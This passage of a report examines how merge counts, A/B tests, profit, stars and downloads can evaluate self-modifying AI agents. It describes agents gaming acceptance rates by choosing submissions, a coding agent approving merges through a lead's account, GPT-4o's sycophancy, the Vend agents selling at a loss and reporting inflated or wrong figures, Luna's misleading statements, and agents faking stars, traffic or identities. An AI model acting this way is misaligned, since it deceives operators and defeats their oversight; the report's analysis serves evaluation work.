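In the last row, the agent has become so much worse at hard bugs that maintainers merge only one of its ten fixes for them. Compared with the first row, it has more than doubled its merge rate and raised its merge count from 4 to 91, but only by choosing what to submit. Its users save less than half as much time as they did in the first row.

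Counting only merged patches rewards volume. An agent that files 1,000 poor patches and gets 2% of them merged has 20 merges, five times as many as the agent that fixed four hard bugs. If only the merge rate is used, an agent can raise its score by filing fewer patches. Reporting hard and trivial changes separately would show the fall from 40% to 10% on hard bugs, if someone other than the agent decides which changes are hard.

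The extra proposals also use up the reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 100 trivial changes take more than eight hours, and two volunteers may never get to the hard fixes. By choosing which proposals to submit, the agent sets the denominator of its acceptance rate and can also reduce how much of its most important work gets reviewed.

### A company that doubled its merges

A target for merges doesn't always lead to trivial changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

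By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI use may not explain the whole increase, and He and colleagues' more conservative estimate is that it multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

The developers apparently didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The study by He and colleagues does not establish how much the added code was worth, and the longer changes may partly reflect wordier AI-written code. These developers also had colleagues who would notice a flood of trivial changes. An acceptance loop has no such restraint and keeps any edit that raises the acceptance count.

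The larger change was in how the company reviewed code. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat and found that AI-written changes merged as often as others of similar size by the same author, but the share that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. A merge in 2026 also involved less human reading than one in early 2025, although both counted equally towards the target.

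### Approval without scrutiny

Thin review is common in open source too. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7% of agents' pull requests in the AIDev subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Popular projects seem to be stricter. In those with at least 500 stars, people commented on 89% of the agents' closed pull requests, and the merge rate was only 61%.

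The best measurement of inattentive approval comes from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do push back on more substantial questions.

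Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. The decline over a session is still relevant to the library agent, because a maintainer who has just approved 60 spelling corrections may be in much the same state as a tester who has just approved 60 commands. Filing trivial changes could therefore raise the approval rate for later proposals, without the persuasion studied in the experiments on human judges.

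### Two readings of a flat revert rate

If people have become less careful about accepting changes, more bad changes should get through and leave some evidence later. The usual evidence is reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even as human review declined.

Reviewing less may have done the company little harm, either because AI reviewers and automated tests caught what people used to catch or because the code improved. He and colleagues found some support for this. After adjusting for how busy authors were in general, they found that the author of a merged AI-written change was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository over the next week than to open a new feature.

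An unchanged revert rate can also mean that developers are missing more defects. Suppose 4 of every 100 changes are defective, and developers notice and revert half of them, which gives 2 reverts. Later, 8 of every 100 are defective, but developers read less of the code and notice only a quarter of the defects, which again gives 2 reverts. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it, and the revert rate doesn't count those repairs.

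He and colleagues had no records of outages or customers' bug reports, so they can't separate these readings. The check on later bug fixes slightly favours the first reading, but a bug gets fixed only if someone notices it. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which their data support. Defects may still have built up slowly in code that nobody read.

#### Other evidence after the merge

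Studies of open-source code give some reason to take the second reading seriously. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that projects reverted 10.5% of Claude Code's merged changes within 90 days, a rate not detectably different from the human one. The sample had only 267 changes, so the odds of a revert could be from 40% lower to 36% higher than for human changes. Claude Code's additions also contained slightly more warning signs of security problems than human code did, but the revert rates did not show this difference.

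*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia, 2026) tracked merged code in 182 projects. Agents' code needed about as much maintenance overall as human code, but more of that maintenance was correcting faults, and the agents introduced more security weaknesses. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes in a project was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, but this correlation is what one would expect if review catches real defects.

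Survival, meaning how long code lasts before someone changes it, is harder to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* describes a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code were corrections. Code can survive because it works, or because nobody uses it or wants to change it. Of these later measures, faults that users report are probably the most informative, since users can find defects in code that no developer has read.

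### Research papers by agents

People can also accept or reject research that an agent proposes. The usual test is to submit the agent's papers to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptance is weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

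Developers also needn't disclose how many papers they submitted. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 60 such papers can expect three acceptances and announce only those. The results of Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, which Kirgis and colleagues list among earlier attempts, are easier to interpret because the record includes the number of submissions. Three of its papers went to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

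Kirgis and colleagues used a more demanding kind of acceptance. They took the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One reviewer objected to concluding from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. A benchmark that scored only the engineering would not have detected these problems.

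The reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a tiny sample, although repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The reviewers' written reasons are stronger evidence than their scores, because other experts can check those reasons against the paper that is now public.

The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. But the subagent may not have been any better at judging quality. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

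### What one human merge establishes

A reviewer's acceptance is evidence of a proposal's quality only to the extent that the reviewer accepts good proposals more often than bad ones. Figures from METR and Anthropic allow a rough comparison of careful and tired reviewers.

METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the patches with a good record. In a small check of patches that failed the automated tests, they approved a patch for 1 of 27 issues, or about 4%. If half of all proposals were bad and these rates applied, about 95% of the accepted ones would be good. At permission prompts, users approve roughly 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones. If half of the commands were dangerous, only 53% of the approved ones would be safe, barely more than the 50% that would result from approving everything.

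In the earlier bound on acceptance rules, the distance between good and bad is about 0.64 for the maintainers' decisions and 0.11 for the permission prompts. The 0.64 figure is less certain because it depends on a single approval. It also overstates how well the maintainers detect bad patches, since they would approve a patch with a subtle flaw more often than one that fails its tests.

A single merge shows that an account with merge permission accepted the change. If the person behind the account ran the code or read it closely, the merge is good evidence that the change works and that the project wants it. The merge record alone doesn't show whether they did. It also can't show that the change has no hidden defects or that it was worth more than whatever else the agent could have proposed.

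The operator of a self-modifying system wants to know whether an edit to the agent made it better, but the maintainer judges the agent's patch. One merge after an edit can't show that the edit helped, because the previous version of the agent might have produced the same patch.

### When another model does the reviewing

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over routine review, leaving people to handle high-risk changes, unfamiliar designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable. Anthropic's experiment supports this for one narrow task. Its automated check, which doesn't tire after 50 prompts as a human reviewer might, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed.

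But a command and its context usually show whether it is dangerous, while a patch and its context often don't show whether the project needs it. A model that reads only the patch and its description has the same limits as the transcript-bound judge in the sign-up experiment. It also repeats its mistakes from patch to patch, as tests that share a mistaken assumption do, so forty approvals from one model are much weaker evidence than forty independent ones. A loop can also submit thousands of candidates to a model and keep whatever passes, which no volunteer reviewer would tolerate.

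Approval logs may not show when an agent has replaced a human reviewer. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) identified an agent as the approver in only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had already finished reviewing and a bot only carried out the merge. But the logs record accounts, so an agent that uses a person's account can't be identified from them. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found this happening at his own startup. Of 263 merges that met the company's rule requiring a second person's approval, 71 (27%) depended solely on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead. Manji also notes that GitHub's own AI reviewer can now give approvals that count towards a project's required number.

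If a self-modifying system can approve changes through a maintainer's account, it has write access to the merge count, so the count is no longer an external signal. Manji could separate the agents' approvals from people's only because he had saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The transcripts didn't show whether the agent was passing on the lead's decision or making the decision itself because the lead had left it to the agent.

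## What customer behaviour and external counts measure in practice

A maintainer accepts a change before anyone has used it. Customers respond later, by buying, returning or leaving, and their behaviour is closer to what the operator of a self-modifying system wants to know. But sales also change for reasons unrelated to the system, so the operator has to work out how much of any rise or fall a modification caused.

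### Randomised online experiments

The standard method is a randomised online experiment, or A/B test. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the current version or the modified one and keeps them on it. It logs whether the visitor reached the part that differs (the exposure) and whether they bought anything within a period the operator fixed in advance (the outcome). Both groups visit during the same holidays, price changes and news, so if one group buys more by a margin too large to put down to chance, the modification is the likely cause. The system under test shouldn't control the assignment, because it could send the customers most likely to buy to the modified version.

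Purchases are rare, so these experiments need a lot of visitors. The number needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the purchase rates with the incumbent and the candidate. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If 2% of visitors buy with the incumbent, the formula gives:

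| Purchase rate with the candidate | Relative improvement | Visitors needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00% | 50% | 3,800 |
| 2.20% | 10% | 81,000 |
| 2.02% | 1% | 7.7 million |

A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need more than five months to detect a 10% improvement. According to *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018), successful experiments at technology companies usually improve a metric by only a fraction of a percent.

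An experiment also needs more visitors when some of them never see the change. The same paper cites a study in which users saw only half of the advertisements a system served. If half of a shop's visitors never reach the part of the page that changed, a 10% improvement among those who do becomes 5% across all visitors, and the experiment needs about 315,000 visitors per version. Counting only exposed visitors reduces this to about 161,000. That comparison is fair only if the operator identifies exposure the same way for both versions and the modification can't affect who is exposed.

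Before looking at purchases, the operator should check that the group sizes match the planned split. With 10,000 visitors and a planned 50:50 split, each group will usually be within about 100 of 5,000. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 5,200 to 4,800 only about once in 16,000 experiments, so a fault is a far more likely explanation. For example, the candidate's page might crash on old phones before the software logs the visit. Those visitors bought nothing, so leaving them out makes the candidate's purchase rate look better than it is.

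Group sizes can match even when the participants in an experiment are unrepresentative. When METR tried to measure how much AI tools speed up developers, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

### How few plausible ideas work

Ron Kohavi, who led online experimentation at Microsoft, and his co-authors popularised the finding that plausible ideas seldom improve the metric they target. Park and Choi relied on such findings to defend their simulated sign-up task. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that 70% of promising ideas fail, rising to 80% to 90% in well-optimised systems. It adds that the effort needed to code an idea is a poor guide to its value, citing small changes to Google's colour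 scheme that were worth more than $200 million a year.

A self-modifying system that has found its easy gains is in much the same position as a well-optimised product. Suppose 200 of its next 1,000 candidate changes would raise the purchase rate from 2% to 2.2%, and the other 800 would do nothing. In experiments with 81,000 visitors per version, about 160 of the useful changes and 20 of the useless ones would pass.

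With only 10,000 visitors per version, the experiments would still accept 20 worthless candidates but only about 33 good ones, so nearly four in ten accepted changes would be worthless. The measured gains of accepted candidates would also be too high, because a candidate would pass only if its measured gain were at least 0.4 percentage points, twice a good candidate's true gain.

### More code, but no more use

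Even a well-run experiment is useful only if it measures the right outcome, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI coding tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table combines the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

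| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and shipping it. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, so extra code is held up until people can review, integrate and release it.

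The gap between commits and releases also varied by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code made three times as many commits and 29% more releases. Those who adopted OpenAI's Codex as a local agent nearly doubled their commits, but their releases didn't measurably change. An operator who looked only at commits would have judged both tools very successful.

This was an observational study, so some of the increase may reflect developers adopting new tools when they're about to be busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, and found a lasting rise of about 23% in commits. That is far below the AI tools' effect on commits, but not far below their effect on releases.

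Release counts don't measure whether anyone uses the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

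The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps don't help people find software that suits them better, but this seems too strong. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of those apps could be better than the ones they replaced.

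The reason usage stayed flat is less certain. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time than before to discover them. The data also cover barely a year of agent-built software, and a good app can take more than three months to attract users.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows a similar gap between an early measure and a later one. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has increased code contributions by only 3.6%.

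For a self-modifying coding agent, a rise in commits or pull requests is weak evidence that anyone benefits. A rise in usage is better evidence, but flat or falling usage is harder to interpret, because more things besides code quality can hold usage back.

### Customers who liked the wrong model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

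Before launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease and released the update.

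OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show its model's sycophancy in enough detail. These tests record signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how they use the model. The signals are external, but users' immediate approval was a poor proxy for whether the model was good for them.

The ratings were also not fully independent of training, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards. A live test that counts thumbs therefore partly repeats the measure that shaped the model. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably contributed to the sycophancy by weakening the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and the update included several other changes.

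A small test can also miss harm to a minority. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A problem that affected one user in 1,000 would reach 500,000 of them, but a test with 5,000 users would include only about five affected users.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on qualitative grounds even when the A/B tests look good. The case supports giving expert testers a veto, but it is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A self-modifying loop that accepts whatever customers rate highly has no such check unless the operator adds one.

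### What profit reveals about an AI shopkeeper

A shop can raise its sales by charging too little, so sales can mislead as a measure of performance, even though they seem safer than ratings because customers must spend money to buy something. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, saw this problem in a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius.

The Decoder reported that Claudius was good at finding unusual items that customers requested, such as Dutch specialty foods. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says staff persuaded it to sell products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The business lost money even though its customers were happy and its sales were real.

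In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash's reports were enthusiastic. In one, Cash claimed that the business had gone overnight from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". In another, Cash gave the gap to a $15,000 revenue target as $12,287.25, although its own figures implied $12,350.80.

Cash was also supposed to stop the shop giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An operator who counted only discounts would have seen a large improvement. Profit includes all four, so it still reflects a loss that moves from one category to another.

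Profit improved, and weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. However, Anthropic changed many things over the same period without a comparison group, so we can't tell from profit which modification was responsible. Anthropic credits procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times, and thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash. The staff who were its customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profit even if Claudius had learned nothing.

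Making a profit also wouldn't have ruled out bad conduct. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a staff member pointed out that US law bans onion futures. If the contract had made money, it would have counted as a success when measured by profit.

#### Andon Market

Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. As at the office shop, people choose the underlying model, so this isn't a fully self-modifying system. But the operator still has to judge the agent's work without relying on the agent's own account of it.

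Thirteen days in, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing, which was almost bound to be true because a new shop starts from zero. An early bzh.life report, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting in Ukrainian, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Some of that may be the normal cost of opening, and revenue can grow while a business loses money. But someone who read only Luna's post would not have known about the loss.

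Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about $250 of that, and the rest would have to cover stock, wages and everything else, unless Luna meant earnings after the cost of goods. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna also expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. In mid-September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGATE article under a headline saying that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A journalist's visit is weaker evidence than the shop's accounts would be, but it suggests that the profit forecast was wrong.

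Luna's statements about its own actions are unreliable too. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. These look more like errors than deception, and an operator can catch them by checking the agent's statements against purchase orders and saved documents.

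### Counts that someone can forge

An outside party may record a count without checking what it records. GitHub stars are the best-studied example. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. It also searched for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other, as they would if a seller controlled them.

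The search found about 6 million suspicious stars on GitHub. They never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated in certain projects. In July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Nobody can confirm that a particular star is fake, but about 90% of the projects with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the missing projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

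Fake stars attracted few real users. A study by He, Kapravelos and colleagues linked 738 published packages to projects with suspected fake-star campaigns. The median package had 380 stars, but about 70% had no other packages depending on them. Buying stars was associated with slightly more real stars for up to two months and fewer afterwards. The early increase was about a fifth as large as the one associated with real stars. The study can't establish that fake stars caused the later decline, because maintainers who buy stars may also neglect their projects.

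The detector ignores any project with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. This makes sense for catching sellers, who usually offer batches of 50 or 100, but an agent that raised its library from 3 stars to 30 would not be detected. Buying two batches of 50 would also bring a project to about 100 stars, the threshold that many studies of agents' pull requests use to select popular projects.

#### Downloads and the system's own visits

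Download counts can be inflated without anyone meaning to cheat. Software teams often reinstall a package every time they test their code. If a company runs 40 tests a day and each one downloads the package, the registry could record 1,200 downloads a month from one user. If the company's testing software then began storing a local copy, the count could fall to almost nothing, even though the company used the package as much as before.

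A self-modifying system can also generate its own traffic. An agent that checks its documentation page every hour adds 720 visits a month. If 100 people also visit once each, the total is 820. If a later version of the agent checks every half hour, the total rises to 1,540, an increase of 88% with no new readers. The audit described earlier had the same problem because its sample included sessions from an internal account.

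Filtering out the system's known accounts and network addresses helps, as long as the system can't edit the list. The operator can also pause the agent for a few days and see whether traffic falls. This should expose automatic visits, but not stars or accounts the agent has already bought.

#### What one false unit costs

Some counts are much harder to fake than others. The table lists them from easiest to hardest. This order is a judgement based on how each count works, since nobody has measured how hard all of them are to fake.

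| Count | What it takes to fake one unit |
|---|---|
| Page view | One automated request |
| Download | One automated request for a file |
| Star | An account, which a seller can reuse for many projects |
| Comment or bug report from an outsider | An account and a believable message |
| Another project that depends on the package | A second project, which must have real users of its own to look convincing |
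| Purchase | The price, minus any money that returns to the buyer |
| Renewal several months later | The price again, and the wait |

He, Kapravelos and colleagues describe bug reports, pull requests and comments as considerably harder to fake than stars, and found that accounts in star campaigns rarely produced them. But their data end in 2024, and a language model can now write a believable bug report in seconds. The agent in AISI's evaluation also created false identities to support its own proposal. Comments are probably much closer to stars now in how easy they are to fake.

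Purchases are expensive to fake only if the buyer doesn't get the money back. If an agent spends $1,000 of its own budget on its own product and the payment processor keeps 3%, the agent adds $1,000 to recorded revenue at a cost of $30. Profit would fall by $30, so it is a better measure than revenue here, as long as it is calculated from accounts that include the agent's budget.

The number of fake entries needed to change the result also matters. If a project has no real users, one fake user is enough to make it look used, so evaluators should check who is behind the first few entries even when a count is hard to fake.

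### Delay, seasons and novelty

The counts that are hardest to fake also tend to be slow to arrive. If customers decide whether to renew after 30 days and the agent modifies itself every day, today's renewals reflect a version from 30 modifications ago. The operator can record which version each customer met, which corrects the attribution but doesn't shorten the wait. A loop that uses only quick outcomes will favour modifications that help early and do harm later, such as offering a discount that persuades people to buy this week what they would have bought next week.

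Seasonal changes can also be larger than any improvement the agent makes. If a gift shop's sales rise by 40% every December, almost any modification made at the end of November will look successful. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier, as Demirer and colleagues did, removes the seasonal pattern but not the effects of other changes during that year. Randomly assigning customers to the old or the modified agent deals with both problems, because the two groups shop on the same days.

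The effect of novelty is harder to remove, since customers may try a feature just because it is new, and only one group has it. The operator can check whether the difference fades among people who have used the candidate for several weeks. Publicity can have a similar effect on a whole business, though according to Luna's own post, novelty brings people in only once. Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run café in Stockholm. According to a passage Willison quotes, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Staff began displaying the agent's strangest orders on a shelf that customers could see. If the shelf drew curious visitors, the agent's bad orders could have raised the café's sales.

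A single shop usually can't show two versions of its manager to different customers on the same day. It could choose at random which version runs each week, but this gives far fewer observations. Suppose a shop's weekly sales average about $3,500, with a standard deviation of $700. After 20 weeks, ten with each version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one version sold about 25% more than the other. Even that assumes that customers who had a bad experience one week don't stay away the next, when the other version is in charge.

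## How to interpret a count that stays at zero

After six months and 40 proposals, the library agent's merge count is still zero. The count is external and nobody has tampered with it, but the zero could have very different causes. The agent's patches may be worthless, they may be reasonable but unlucky, or nobody may have opened them.

### An upper bound on the acceptance rate

Suppose maintainers decide on each proposal independently and accept it with probability p. The chance that they accept none of n proposals is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

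(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the approximation for more than 30 observations, though even at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in a larger series and 12 in 100 in a much smaller one.

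For the library agent, n should be the exposure, not the number of proposals filed:

| Proposals decided | Accepted | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 12 | 0 | 22% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | None | None |

In the last row, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, so the zero is no evidence about quality. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If 99% of a city's residents respond and report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

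The 95% figure means that if the true acceptance rate were above 7.2%, 40 refusals in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%, because that probability also depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much those earlier beliefs can matter. In its example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new dye for medical scans, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. When the paper assumed that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, which harmed 0.15% of patients, the bound fell to 0.11%. Even starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral gave bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

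Statistical software can also give a different number for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that its "95% interval" provides 97.5% confidence when the count is zero, so the upper limit for 0 of 40 is 8.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula over the rule of three because it works at any confidence level. An operator who accepts 80% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.20 in that formula, which lowers the bound to 3.9%.

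### Related proposals and a shared reviewer

The formula still works if the proposals have different chances of acceptance, but it then bounds their average chance. The decisions must be independent, though, and 40 decisions by one or two maintainers on similar patches probably aren't.

Suppose the agent filed eight variants of each of five ideas. Survey researchers adjust for groups like these with the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 40 decisions carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the bound rises from 7.2% to 29%. If all eight variants of an idea always succeed or fail together, the 40 decisions carry only as much information as five independent ones, and the bound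 is 45%.

This adjustment is only a rough guide when the count is zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, points out that an effective sample size describes the precision of an average and doesn't determine the chance of an unbroken run of zeros. It constructs two models with the same average success rate and the same correlation between attempts, but different long-run behaviour. Applying them to 40 proposals with an average acceptance rate of 10% gives:

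| How the decisions are related | Chance of 0 of 40 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5% |
| Reviewers' acceptance rates vary gradually (correlation 0.1) | 20% |
| 47% of reviewers never accept, and the rest accept 19% (correlation 0.1) | 47% |
| Prediction from the effective sample size (about eight) | 42% |

Either of the correlated models could describe a single shared reviewer. In the model where some reviewers never accept anything, 40 refusals make it almost certain that the agent has such a reviewer, but they provide very little evidence about its patches.

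A perfect run can be a sign that the outcomes are linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that, in some scenarios, a long failure-free record should give less confidence in safety-critical software than a record with some failures. For the library agent, 1 merge in 40 would be far more informative than none, because it would show that the maintainers don't refuse everything.

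### Six stages between a patch and the count

A merge reaches the count only after six things have happened. The agent makes a proposal, the proposal reaches the project, a maintainer sees it, decides on it and accepts it, and the counter records the acceptance. The expected count is therefore a product:

merges recorded = proposals made × share delivered × share seen × share decided × share accepted × share recorded

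Each share is a fraction of the proposals that passed the previous stage. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses a shorter version of this chain for automated security checks, and warns that a change in how often a system attempts a task doesn't show that its answers have improved.

The count is zero if any share is zero, but several moderate losses can also produce a zero. Suppose 90% of the 40 proposals arrive, maintainers open half of those, decide on 60% of the ones they open, and accept 20% of the ones they decide on. On average, about 11 proposals then get a decision and about two are merged, but there is an 11% chance that none are merged.

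| Stage | What a zero at this stage would mean | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Made | The agent produced no proposals, perhaps because a script crashed | Count the saved patches |
| Delivered | An expired password, a spam filter or a wrong address stopped them | Look for them on the project's page from someone else's account |
| Seen | Nobody opened them | Ask the maintainers |
| Decided | People opened them and left them undecided | Count those that a person merged or closed, leaving out automatic closures |
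| Accepted | People refused every one | Read their reasons, then submit a patch known to be good |
| Recorded | People used the work but the counter missed it | Make one test merge and check that the count rises |

Most of these tests take only minutes, so it makes sense to run them before rewriting the agent. The last stage is the easiest to overlook. A maintainer might like a fix, copy it into their own code and close the agent's proposal. The count would then stay at zero even though the library contains the agent's work. Searching the library for the agent's changes would reveal this.

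Drug safety researchers have a similar problem, because doctors and patients don't report every side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a count of zero merges or sales.

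### A broken channel or worthless proposals

Suppose the operator hasn't run any of these tests yet. Before looking at the count, they think there is a 10% chance that the channel is broken, so that no proposal could produce a recorded merge. They think there is a 90% chance that the channel works and maintainers accept 10% of proposals.

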